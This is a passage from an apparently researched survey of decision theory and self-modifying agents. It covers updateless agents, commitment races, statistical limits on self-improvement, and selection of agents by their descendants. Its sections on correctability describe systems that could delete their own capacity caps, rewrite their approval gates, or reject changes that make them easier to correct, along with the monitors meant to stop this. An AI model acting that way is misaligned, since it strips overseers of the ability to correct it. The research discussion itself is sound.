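*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposes a rule for such an agent, now known as updateless decision theory. The agent treats its decision as the output of a program that has received a certain input. It considers everything that depends on that output and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities. In Nesov's game, the output "pay" costs $100 after tails and brings $10,000 after heads, when the predictor works out what the agent would have done. The agent gives each outcome a weight of one half even when it can see that the coin landed tails.

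The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

An updateless successor can still use the result of the coin toss in other decisions. Suppose the same toss determines which of two paths is open to a rover that day, and taking the open one is worth $500.

| Successor | From the predictor | From the path | Total |
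|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the coin, and pays by standing order | 4,950 | 250 | 5,200 |
| Sees the coin and acts on it in both decisions | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Sees the coin and uses it only to choose a path | 4,950 | 500 | 5,450 |

### With and without a predictor

When nobody is predicting the agent, Dai's rule leads to ordinary learning. In his example, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability for red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score always states the share of red among the remaining balls, as a Bayesian would. This share is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

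The two methods agree because the agent's score after one series of balls does not depend on what it would have said after another. The best overall policy is therefore to respond to each series separately in the best way. Good's theorem holds, and a predecessor gains nothing from a successor that ignores evidence.

Even with a predictor, the agent should sometimes use what it sees. Demski and colleagues vary the game by using a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and letting the agent watch some trial tosses first. The payment is $10 and the prize is $100. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after the trial tosses the agent actually saw, the agent should use those tosses and pay if its chance of losing is below 10/11. It therefore pays after eight losing trials in a row, when that chance is 9/10, but refuses after ten, when it is 11/12.

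Now suppose the predictor averages over every series of trial tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should ignore the trials and pay even after ten losses, because refusing then would lower its chance of the prize whenever the final toss went well, regardless of how the trials went. The trial tosses should affect the agent's action if and only if they affect the predictor's calculation.

The agent also needs some idea of which predictors it is likely to meet. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to agents that *would refuse* to pay. If the agent meets the rival with probability p and the original predictor otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about one third.

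### Learning or commitment

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off that no decision theory removes. The trade-off applies to mathematical facts as well as coins. A predictor could run the same game on whether the trillionth digit of π is even or odd. An agent that has not worked out the digit has a reason to ensure that its later payment will not depend on the digit. But knowing the digit might help the agent elsewhere, in ways it cannot yet foresee.

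The rover that used the coin only to choose a path got the full benefit of both learning and commitment. This was possible because its maker knew in advance both decisions that the coin would affect. A predecessor usually does not know which situations its successor will meet, so it has to decide, for each fact the successor might learn, whether to let later actions depend on that fact. With three facts, there are eight possible commitments, and with 20 there are more than a million. Many of these cannot be ranked from more open to less open. For example, a successor that ignores only the first fact and one that ignores only the second each use a fact that the other ignores.

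The agent has to use its earlier beliefs to decide which of the things it learns to act on, even though it knew less when it held those beliefs. If it learned everything first and then made a decision that depended on what it had learned, a predictor could still take advantage of that. If the decision did not depend on what it had learned, the agent would be deciding from its earlier beliefs anyway.

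This trade-off matters mainly if games like Nesov's are common, and Soto thinks they are whenever agents with conflicting aims can predict one another.

### A race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose two rovers from rival missions meet on a narrow track, where each can drive on or pull over. For each rover, a crash is worth −10, pulling over while the other drives on is worth −1, and driving on while the other pulls over is worth 0. These payoffs follow an example in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), in which one driver can predict the other perfectly.

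If the second rover is the predictor, the first does worse by responding sensibly to what it sees.

| First rover's policy | What the second rover does | Result for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over if the other drives on | Drives on | −1 |
| Drive on whatever the other does | Pulls over | 0 |

The second policy works only if the other rover has not made the same commitment. Suppose each rover thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to driving on. Its expected payoff is 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 if it commits and −1 if it stays flexible. Both therefore commit, and both get −10. Each would commit at any probability below 10%.

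More thought might have corrected the estimate of 5%, but each rover has a reason not to wait. A flexible rover that works out that its rival has committed will pull over, and a rival that foresees this will commit. Thinking about what the other rover is likely to do can have the same effect as watching it. It is therefore safest to commit before thinking about the other rover, when the estimate is least reliable.

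Macé and colleagues worry that this pressure could lead early general-purpose AI systems to make disastrous commitments. Such a system might not yet have considered, for example, that a rival could have an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

### Would capable agents race?

Several readers doubted Soto's argument. One objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. On this view, learning can harm the agent only if another agent punishes it for knowing something, and the punisher would lose by doing so. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but replied that the trade-off concerns what its *actions* depend on. The objection is right that the agent need not stay ignorant, but two rovers committed to driving on would still crash even if they could see each other perfectly well.

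Another reader proposed a policy that makes it safe to learn about a rival. The rover first tries to agree on something fair, such as tossing a coin to decide who pulls over, which gives each an average of −0.5. If it finds that the rival has committed to driving on, it sometimes drives on too, just often enough to leave the rival worse off than the coin toss would. With these payoffs, that means more than 5% of the time, because a rival that crashes 5% of the time also averages −0.5. Against a committed rival, the rover then gets about −1.45 on average, instead of the −1 it would get by always pulling over.

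This could work well between agents that expect it of each other and agree on what is fair. If they disagree, each may see the other as a bully and punish it. Soto replied that a rival might also punish any agent that tried to enforce a different idea of fairness, so the right policy still depends on what an agent already believed about its rival.

A third reply was that commitments help only when others can predict the agent better than chance, and an agent can prevent this by using random numbers. That may protect an agent from being exploited, but it does not help one that wants to win at Chicken, because a rover can't scare others off the track if they can't predict what it will do.

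Soto accepts that most thinking about rivals may be safe in practice, and that capable agents may notice this before making foolish commitments. People could also teach a young AI system what they already know is safe for it to learn. But he sees no guarantee, and he doubts that most very capable agents would come to agree on how much to let their actions depend on what they learn. Competition might not settle the question either, because an updateless agent bets heavily on its earlier beliefs and may crash, while an agent that always adapts avoids crashes but keeps giving way.

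### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A commitment can also be wrong because its maker overlooked a possibility. Suppose the first rover has committed to driving on, and has considered only rivals that predict this and give way. It then sees the other rover driving on, which it had believed impossible, and realises that some rovers might drive on whatever anyone else does.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan at this point, and the closed-minded rover crashes. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, if it had thought of it then, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. An open-minded rover pulls over if it decides that the probability should have been above 10%.

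This differs from ordinary updating. Suppose the rover decides that the right figure was 5%. It can work out that the rover ahead must be stubborn, because any other would have pulled over. It still drives on and crashes, because by its revised starting beliefs a policy of driving on loses 0.5 on average, while a policy of pulling over loses 1.

A rival can exploit an open-minded agent. If the first rover would settle on a figure of 50%, an ordinary rival can drive on to make it consider that rovers might be stubborn. The first rover then pulls over and gets −1, while a closed-minded rover would have got 0 against the same rival. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised beliefs. They prefer following the best policy, because the only way to avoid exploitation here is to crash into every rover that really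 is stubborn.

They also ask when an open-minded agent would choose to make itself closed-minded. It might do so because others can predict a fixed policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. So even agents that start out open-minded may again face pressure to commit early.

### Paying forever

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) asks how long a successor should go on ignoring a fact. Suppose the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* lost coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that can afford it pays forever, because by its original beliefs the policy is worth $4,950 a week. After two years it has paid $10,400 on account of an outcome that it has long known did not happen.

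This makes sense if those beliefs were right about the coin and the predictor. But a real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it has to start by considering many possibilities, some of them absurd. Demski imagines an agent that initially gives a 50% chance to having been born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is always to act on the latest evidence. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Nesov's predictor on Earth, no matter how clear it becomes that it isn't in Lizard World.

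An updateless agent that is entirely alone could still spend its life serving imaginary predictors if it believed in them at the start. An agent that updated would ignore them as soon as the evidence ruled them out. Being alone therefore protects an updateless agent only if it also originally believed that it was alone.

One remedy is what Demski calls Eventual Learning, in which the agent acts on beliefs that lag behind its evidence but keep moving forward, so that every fact eventually affects what it does. Suppose that in week t the agent acts on what it knew in week t/2, and that the predictor tosses the coin at the start of week 10. The agent will pay from week 10 to week 19 and stop in week 20. Before the toss, the expected value of this policy is 10 × $4,950 = $49,500. Such a successor still gains a good deal from its commitments, and it will not serve the lizards forever. Demski offers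 the condition mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not insist that every rational agent meet it.

He also considers the objection that an agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't, while an updateless agent has no such reason. He replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof of the claim about updateless agents. The following year, Demski and colleagues proved it for an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, assuming that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any rewrite leads to some behaviour, and the agent could have chosen that behaviour without rewriting itself. The proof does not resolve the worry about lizards, because every policy in it is evaluated using the original beliefs. It also does not address whether an agent can trust a later self's reasoning, since the agent makes all its decisions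 in a single calculation at the start.

Another suggestion, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor, is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and knows that the predictor will ask it for $100 up to five times. To maximise expected money, it would pay every time. If it instead maximises the *product* of its final wealth in the two worlds, it pays only twice, since 20,500 × 300 is larger than 30,500 × 200 or any other product. The agent then gives up some of its money in the losing world for gains in the winning one, but not all of it. Demski presents this as a rough illustration, not a worked-out theory.

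His main argument for open-mindedness concerns designers who know exactly what they want an AI system to achieve, but cannot tell which of two sets of starting beliefs matches their own. If the system is updateless about this question, it will keep compromising between the two sets even after it could have found out which is right. The designers would want it to find out and then act on the right set alone.

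They would still have to say which other questions it should treat the same way. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested that an agent should keep to its earlier beliefs about physical events but learn about mathematics. Such an agent would keep paying when it lost a coin toss, but would eventually stop paying when the outcome depended on a digit of π.

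## 2025 to 2026: how self-improvement can destroy the ability to learn

An updateless successor ignores some of its evidence because its maker wanted it to. An agent can also lose the ability to learn by accident, through a series of changes that each looked like an improvement. In October 2025, Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin of Columbia University described how this can happen in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2026 as *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

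Everitt and colleagues studied agents that already know the expected utility of every policy. The agent here has only a limited set of examples, which it uses both to learn and to decide how it will learn. The *utility-learning tension* is the mismatch between the standard it uses to choose changes to itself and the conditions it needs to learn. A change can raise its score on the examples and still leave it less able to learn from them.

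### Learning from examples

Suppose a rover measures how much light the ground ahead reflects, on a scale from −1 to 1, and uses the reading to predict whether the ground is firm. Ground is firm if its reading is above some unknown cut-off. After driving over a number of spots, the rover sets its own cut-off at the lowest reading from any spot that proved firm.

The rover will then make mistakes only on readings between the true cut-off and its own. Its error rate can exceed 10% only if no example fell in the strip just above the true cut-off that contains 10% of all readings. With 29 examples, the chance of this is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So 29 examples give at least a 95% chance that the error rate will be at most 10%. This holds for any mix of terrain, provided the examples are independent draws from the same mix that the rover will encounter later.

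Guarantees of this kind belong to the theory of *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". Let H be a family of predictors, such as all possible cut-offs, and let R(h) be the *risk* of predictor h, meaning its error rate on new cases. H is PAC learnable if some learner can, with enough examples, produce a predictor ĥ for which

R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest risk in H) + ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on the mix of cases, so the guarantee is "distribution-free".

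A family is PAC learnable if and only if its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a family's capacity as the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label a single reading either firm or soft, but no cut-off labels the lower of two readings firm and the higher one soft.

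### Five parts that can change

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* divides a learner into five parts that it might modify.

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on the predictors the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fit more complex curves | Adds predictors |
| Architecture | Add layers or reroute information | Adds predictors if the new structure can express more |
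| Substrate, the machine that runs the learner | Move to a different computer | None if the two machines can compute the same things |
| Algorithm | Switch to another training method | Usually none |
| Metacognition, the rule for considering and approving changes | Require every change to pass a test | Mostly removes predictors |

The algorithm usually affects only which predictor the learner finds within its family, but some settings that look like part of the algorithm, such as a network's depth, change the family itself. If the family's VC dimension is infinite, no training method can restore the guarantee. If it is finite, the guarantee survives a change of method as long as the learner still picks a predictor that fits the examples about as well as any in the family.

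The analysis covers changes to one part at a time, but a real agent may change several, and separate limits on each part do not guarantee a limit on the whole. For example, curves of degree 5 in one measurement have a VC dimension of 6, and straight-line rules in ten measurements have a VC dimension of 11. An agent that makes both changes, using degree-5 curves in ten measurements, has a VC dimension of 3,003.

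The agent accepts a change when it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately, given the evidence it has now. This is a weaker test than the Gödel machine's, which compares a rewrite with everything the unchanged machine might do later. Besides accuracy, utility can include speed or any other aim.

### A learner that keeps adding bends

The paper's worked example is a learner that fits polynomial curves to readings between −1 and 1. It predicts "firm" where the curve is above zero and "soft" where it is below. The learner first chooses a training method from a short list, which doesn't change the family of curves it can choose from. It then raises the degree of its polynomials by one whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can cross zero at most d times, and the family has a VC dimension of d + 1.

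Suppose the rover has 20 evenly spaced readings and the true cut-off is at zero, so the lower ten spots are soft and the upper ten are firm. A faulty sensor recorded the wrong label for the lowest, fifteenth and highest spots. The table shows what happens if each curve crosses zero halfway between readings.

| Degree | VC dimension | Examples it gets wrong | New ground it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
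| 1 | 2 | 3 of 20 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 of 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 of 20 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 of 20 | 15% |

The learner started with the right rule. Each gain in fit then came from bending the curve around a sensor error, which made the curve wrong about the surrounding ground. By degree 19, the learner could fit any labels for these 20 readings, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that its rule was right.

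A learner that counts only its mistakes on the examples would stop at degree 3, because degree 4 brings no improvement. To show that an agent can keep increasing its capacity forever, the paper assumes that the agent's utility never falls when the fit improves and always includes some reward for capacity. For example, utility could be 0.9 times the share of examples the learner gets right, plus 0.1 × k/(k + 1), where k is the VC dimension. Moving from degree 3 to degree 4 then raises utility from 0.935 to 0.938, so the learner makes the change. It reaches a perfect fit at degree 5 and still gains a little from every further degree.

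The general result requires that, from any state, the agent can find a change that raises its VC dimension by at least one and still lets it fit the current examples perfectly. An agent with a utility of this kind will keep accepting such changes, so its capacity will grow without limit.

### The capacity boundary

The *reachable family*, which the paper calls the policy-reachable envelope, contains every predictor the agent could end up using under its own rule for accepting changes. It is usually larger than the family the agent starts with but smaller than the set of all predictors anyone could write. Under Theorem 1, distribution-free learning remains possible after self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable family is finite.

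The argument that a finite K is enough goes as follows:

1. With m independent examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every predictor in the reachable family has a measured error rate within g of its true risk, where g = c√((K + log(1/δ))/m) and c is a constant.
2. The agent ends up with some family H inside the reachable family, and picks the predictor in H with the lowest measured error.
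3. That predictor's true risk is at most g above its measured error. Its measured error is no higher than that of the best predictor in H, which is in turn at most g above the best predictor's true risk.
4. The agent's choice is therefore within 2g of the best in H, and more examples make g as small as anyone likes.

If c is 1, K is 6 and δ is 0.05, then g is about 0.03 with 10,000 examples. It doesn't matter that the agent chose H after looking at the examples, because step 1 covers every predictor it could have chosen.

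If the reachable family has infinite VC dimension, it can label some set of 1,000 cases in every possible way. Suppose these cases are equally common and coin tosses have fixed their labels. After 500 random draws, the agent has seen about 39% of the cases. It can only guess at the rest, so its error rate will average about 30%, even though the reachable family contains a predictor that is always right. With 5,000 examples, it would do just as badly on a similar set of 10,000 cases.

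This shows that no number of examples is enough for every possible world, but the agent may still succeed in the one it inhabits. In the first of these worlds, for example, it would eventually see all 1,000 cases and memorize them.

### Why separate limits are not enough

An agent could keep every version of itself very simple and still have an unlimited reachable family. Suppose each version of the rover contains one fixed list of the readings that mean firm ground. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, since it cannot label even one reading both ways. But if the rover can rewrite itself to contain whichever list fits its examples, it has in effect searched every possible list, and the learning happens in the choice between versions instead of within each one.

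A limited choice of versions does less harm. If the rover could pick from only 1,000 lists, its reachable family could produce every possible labelling of at most nine readings, because ten readings have 1,024 labellings.

The earlier version of the theorem required only that each family the agent could reach have a VC dimension of at most K, which the rover with the lists would satisfy. But the proof assumed that all these families fitted inside one larger family with the same limit. The revised theorem makes this a condition, and the revised paper includes a warning that limiting the VC dimension of each family does not limit that of their union.

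### The two-gate rule

The paper proposes that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests, or gates. The first requires the error rate on *validation* examples, which the agent did not train on, to fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely error in any one measurement and τ is a chosen margin. The second requires the new family to fit inside a fixed reference family, with a VC dimension of at most K(m). This cap can rise with the number of examples m, so an agent that keeps gathering data can keep expanding its family.

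Suppose e is 0.03 and τ is 0.02. A change must then lower the measured error by at least 0.08, say from 0.30 to 0.22. In the worst case, the old predictor's true risk was 0.27 and the new one's is 0.25, an improvement of 0.02. So with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true risk by at least τ.

It follows that the agent can accept only a limited number of changes. If its starting risk is 0.30 and the lowest risk attainable under the cap is 0.10, a margin of 0.02 allows at most

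(0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 changes.

The validation gate would not be reliable without the cap. If an agent tests 1,000 useless predictors, each no better than a coin toss, on the same 100 validation examples, the luckiest will typically get only about a third of them wrong. The cap makes it possible to choose an e that holds for every predictor the agent might test. With the same constants as before, an e of 0.03 requires about 10,000 validation examples if the cap is 6, and more than 110,000 if it is 100.

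The rule also guarantees that the agent's final predictor will be nearly as good as the best one in its *final* family. In an earlier version, the guarantee was that it would be nearly as good as the best predictor anywhere under the cap. The proof does not establish this, because the agent might never move to the family that contains the best predictor, or might reject the move because the improvement was too small to pass the first gate.

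Designers have to set the cap and the margin before the agent sees the validation examples. If they adjust either one to suit the results, they need new validation examples.

The agent must also be unable to rewrite the gates. They belong to the learner's metacognitive part, one of the five parts it can modify. An agent at its cap may find that it could increase its utility with a single rewrite that deletes the cap and raises the degree of its curves. If nothing prevents this rewrite, the reachable family includes everything the agent could become afterwards, so the cap does not limit the family. Amin's proposal to keep a proof checker outside the program's reach would address a similar weakness.

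### Less memory

An agent can lose the ability to learn without adding any predictors. In the paper's example, a learner moves to a machine with a fixed number of memory states, and everything it carries from training to prediction must fit in those states. The learner has to find a cut-off among the whole numbers. The family of possible cut-offs still has a VC dimension of 1, and with ordinary memory 29 examples would again be enough for an error rate of at most 10%.

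Suppose the new machine has three bits of memory, and so eight states. Whatever examples the learner sees, it finishes training in one of these states, so it can use at most eight predictors. Together, eight predictors can label a number in at most 2⁸ = 256 ways, so at least two of the first 257 numbers get the same label from all eight. If the true cut-off lies between those two numbers, and only those two appear, equally often, the learner will be wrong half the time however long it trains.

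Adding a fixed amount of memory would only make the problem appear at larger cut-offs, because the possible cut-offs have no limit. A real rover measures on a limited scale, so it may need only a few bits. The result still matters for knowledge transfer, because a successor can inherit a simple and perfectly suitable family of predictors but have too little memory to store what the examples show. In a two-gate rule, a check on VC dimension alone would not prevent this, although the validation gate might if the learner's performance had already fallen.

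### How much depends on the assumptions

The agent in these results is short-sighted. It compares its utility just before and just after a change, using evidence it already has. A more far-sighted rover that knew its sensor was wrong about 15% of the time would expect some errors among its 20 examples and have good reason to stay at degree 1. A Gödel machine with suitable axioms about sampling could refuse the higher degrees for the same reason. The three researchers defend their choice of agent by pointing out that automated systems often choose among models by repeatedly checking the same validation data, and that coding agents edit programs until the visible tests pass.

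The reward for capacity is harder to defend. An agent that values capacity for its own sake will tend to acquire more of it, so assuming this reward assumes much of the destruction result. Without the reward, a learner with a fixed set of examples will stop adding capacity once it fits them all, if not sooner. But Theorem 1 doesn't need the reward, since it depends only on what the agent could become.

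Even without such a reward, a learner's capacity can grow too fast for its data if new examples keep arriving. When 15% of labels are wrong at random, fitting 1,000 readings perfectly takes a polynomial of about degree 255, and fitting 10,000 takes one of about degree 2,550. A learner that always fitted its data perfectly would have a VC dimension of about a quarter of its number of examples, however many it collected, so the bound g would never shrink towards zero.

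All the guarantees assume that examples are independent draws from a world that stays the same. This excludes most agents that explore, because their actions determine what they see. A rover that never leaves the old path gets no examples from the new one, and limiting its capacity won't help it predict what is there. The paper allows for some departures from this assumption, such as choosing examples in a way that depends on their labels, if standard statistical corrections are made. More generally, it treats independent draws as a baseline and argues that a theory of more realistic agents will have to keep the capacity condition or replace it. That is reasonable for a first result, but the theorem does not yet cover an agent choosing whether to run a test that uses a lot of resources for its successor's benefit.

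Practitioners object more directly that large neural networks often predict new cases well, even though they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples and could fit random labels. Their training seems to favour simpler rules among the many that fit. The researchers reply that this may let one large model predict well despite its size, but an agent that repeatedly expands its capacity adds risk with every change and cannot rely on the same effect each time.

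They offer no proof of this, and the theorem cannot supply one. It says that a guarantee for every possible world is lost, while the success of large networks concerns the kinds of data people actually have. (The errors of choice that Tětek and colleagues studied also grow from one successor to the next, but for a different reason, since those agents know the probabilities and simply choose carelessly.)

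The objection also affects how useful the two-gate rule is. For a common type of network, a standard upper bound on VC dimension is proportional to W log W, where W is the number of adjustable weights. With a million weights and a constant of 1, this is about 14 million. If the rule capped capacity in proportion to 50,000 training examples, it would reject such a network, even though networks of that size often learn well from that much data. The researchers accept that the rule will be only as permissive as the available capacity estimates allow. They say the main open problem is finding better estimates for agents that change several parts at once.

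### Staying correctable

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the result to AI safety. They argue that testing a self-modifying system's present behaviour is not enough, because the system may later change how it learns. They want it to stay *teachable*, meaning that after any series of permitted changes it can still learn from people's corrections and apply them to new situations.

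The argument concerns the system's capacity relative to the number of corrections people can supply. If the capacity is too large, the system can treat each correction as an exception. For example, a rover that uses a high-degree curve to label readings might be told that one it labelled firm is really soft. It could add a narrow dip to the curve at that reading and change nothing else. It would then pass a test on that reading but repeat the mistake on nearby ones.

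Wang and colleagues are equally worried about systems that become too rigid. Their set of five parts keeps representation, algorithm and metacognition but replaces architecture and substrate with memory and the source of reward. A system might drop distinctions that bring it no reward but that people need to explain a correction, such as the difference between consent and its absence. It might also give corrections less weight while continuing to learn from its other rewards, or adopt a rule of rejecting any change that would make it easier to correct.

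A cap on capacity does not prevent a system from losing its ability to learn. A rover whose only predictor is "all ground is firm" has a VC dimension of 0, and it satisfies Theorem 1 because it has no other predictor to choose from. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a minimum, which would require a system to reject changes that leave it too unresponsive to corrections. They also suggest reserving some of its capacity for corrections alone. To enforce these rules, they consider outside approval, hardware limits and monitors that the system cannot alter, and note that each has weaknesses.

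They tested part of the idea on a small artificial classification task. One learner stopped training when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.40, and another continued to 5.76. The earlier paper had shown that, for smooth problems, the expected gap between a learner's error on new cases and its error on training examples is at most a constant times this sum, divided by the number of examples. The two learners were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second.

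Both learners then received the same small set of corrections. The first improved by 0.50 percentage points on similar cases and the second by 0.44. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the reported margins on the two improvements were about 0.39 and 0.33 points, several times larger than the difference itself. Neither learner rewrote itself, and the experimenters chose when each one stopped training. The study therefore tests whether extra training makes a learner harder to correct, not whether an agent would choose to become harder to correct.

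## 2020 to 2026: selecting agents by what their descendants achieve

An outside process that keeps the agents with the best scores and discards the rest can lead a lineage to invest in its later members, even if none of its agents care about them. When an agent's actions affect later scores, the process favours policies that make things easier for whichever policy acts next.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, looked for this effect in learners designed to optimize only their present performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

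An incentive for this behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would, with enough training, pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if no amount of training would make it do so. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive without changing the measure of performance.

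### Playing against a past self

In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor above one half. The same threshold applied to the rover's trial of the new path. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should always defect.

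With ordinary training, it almost always did. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to every learner's training settings. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

Cooperation arises partly because the outer loop scores each learner at the end of an interval, when its earlier choices have already affected its reward. But cooperation also appeared when each interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate one step earlier. Habitual cooperators therefore tend to get 0 and habitual defectors −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators, even though each of them would have gained 0.5 by defecting on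 that step.

Two control experiments support this account. In the first, a different outer loop adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over each interval, and they cooperated only when intervals were longer than one step. The second used Q-learning with no outer loop, which can still be misled by the correlation between successive choices. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

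None of these learners had a goal that extended beyond the present step. The selection process supplied the concern for the future.

In the other test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If its guess for one number was above 0.5, the other number would be zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but removes the other number's variance at the next, so it lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25. Again, ordinary training did not produce learners that used this strategy, but population-based training often did.

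Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves another learner's next reward and gains no advantage over it. Similarly, a rover would have no reason to run a trial if only a rival mission received the result. With ten learners and one-step intervals, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

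Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing an article there increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and users' interests more. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way changed users more for the same accuracy. Below 60% they changed users less, perhaps because only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so it shows only that population-based training can increase the change.

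### Successors that change their own tasks

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* later bounded how far such shifts can distort the comparison between an agent and its successor. It compares the successor's improvement on the tasks its predecessor received with its improvement on the tasks that arrive once users have responded to it. The two figures can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new mixes of tasks, which is roughly the share of tasks that would have to change to turn one mix into the other.

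Suppose a new recommender is 5 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor on the present audience, but introducing it would change 8% of that audience. Once the audience has settled, the new recommender's accuracy could be anywhere from 3 points below its predecessor's to 13 points above it. A designer who compares only the final figures would credit the new recommender with any accuracy it gained by driving readers away.

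A fixed benchmark prevents this because every agent gets the same tasks, whatever its predecessors did. Predecessors can then affect later scores only through what they pass on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents edit their own code and used benchmark scores instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. Each agent is a fixed language model plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to such a program are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

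The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children makes it less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and makes the change in a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

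Suppose an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.10, while one with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of 0.30. The system is then three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, because there is less evidence about what that agent's children can do.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects. The initial agent had solved 20%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one.

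Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and the full system did better than both. In one, the initial agent made every edit, and progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working agent, and one bad edit made later improvements harder.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. An algorithm that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. This suggests that an agent's score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve, but the evidence is modest because most agents attempted at most 60 tasks. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average will score below 34% or above 46% on 60 tasks about a third of the time, so some of the apparent setbacks may have been due to chance.

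Some of the improvements carried over to another model and another set of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent with the same model. The same agent design raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

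Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark, told the agents to improve themselves, fixed the rule for picking parents and discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. So the agents did not decide for themselves that better successors were worth having. An agent that preferred a successor unable to learn, as some theoretical agents do, would have left no descendants. The experiment can therefore show which changes this selection rule favours, but not what kind of successor an agent would choose for its own purposes.

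### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself, since both involve editing code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group that includes Schmidhuber, instead evaluates an agent by what its descendants have achieved. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as combining the results of an agent's whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

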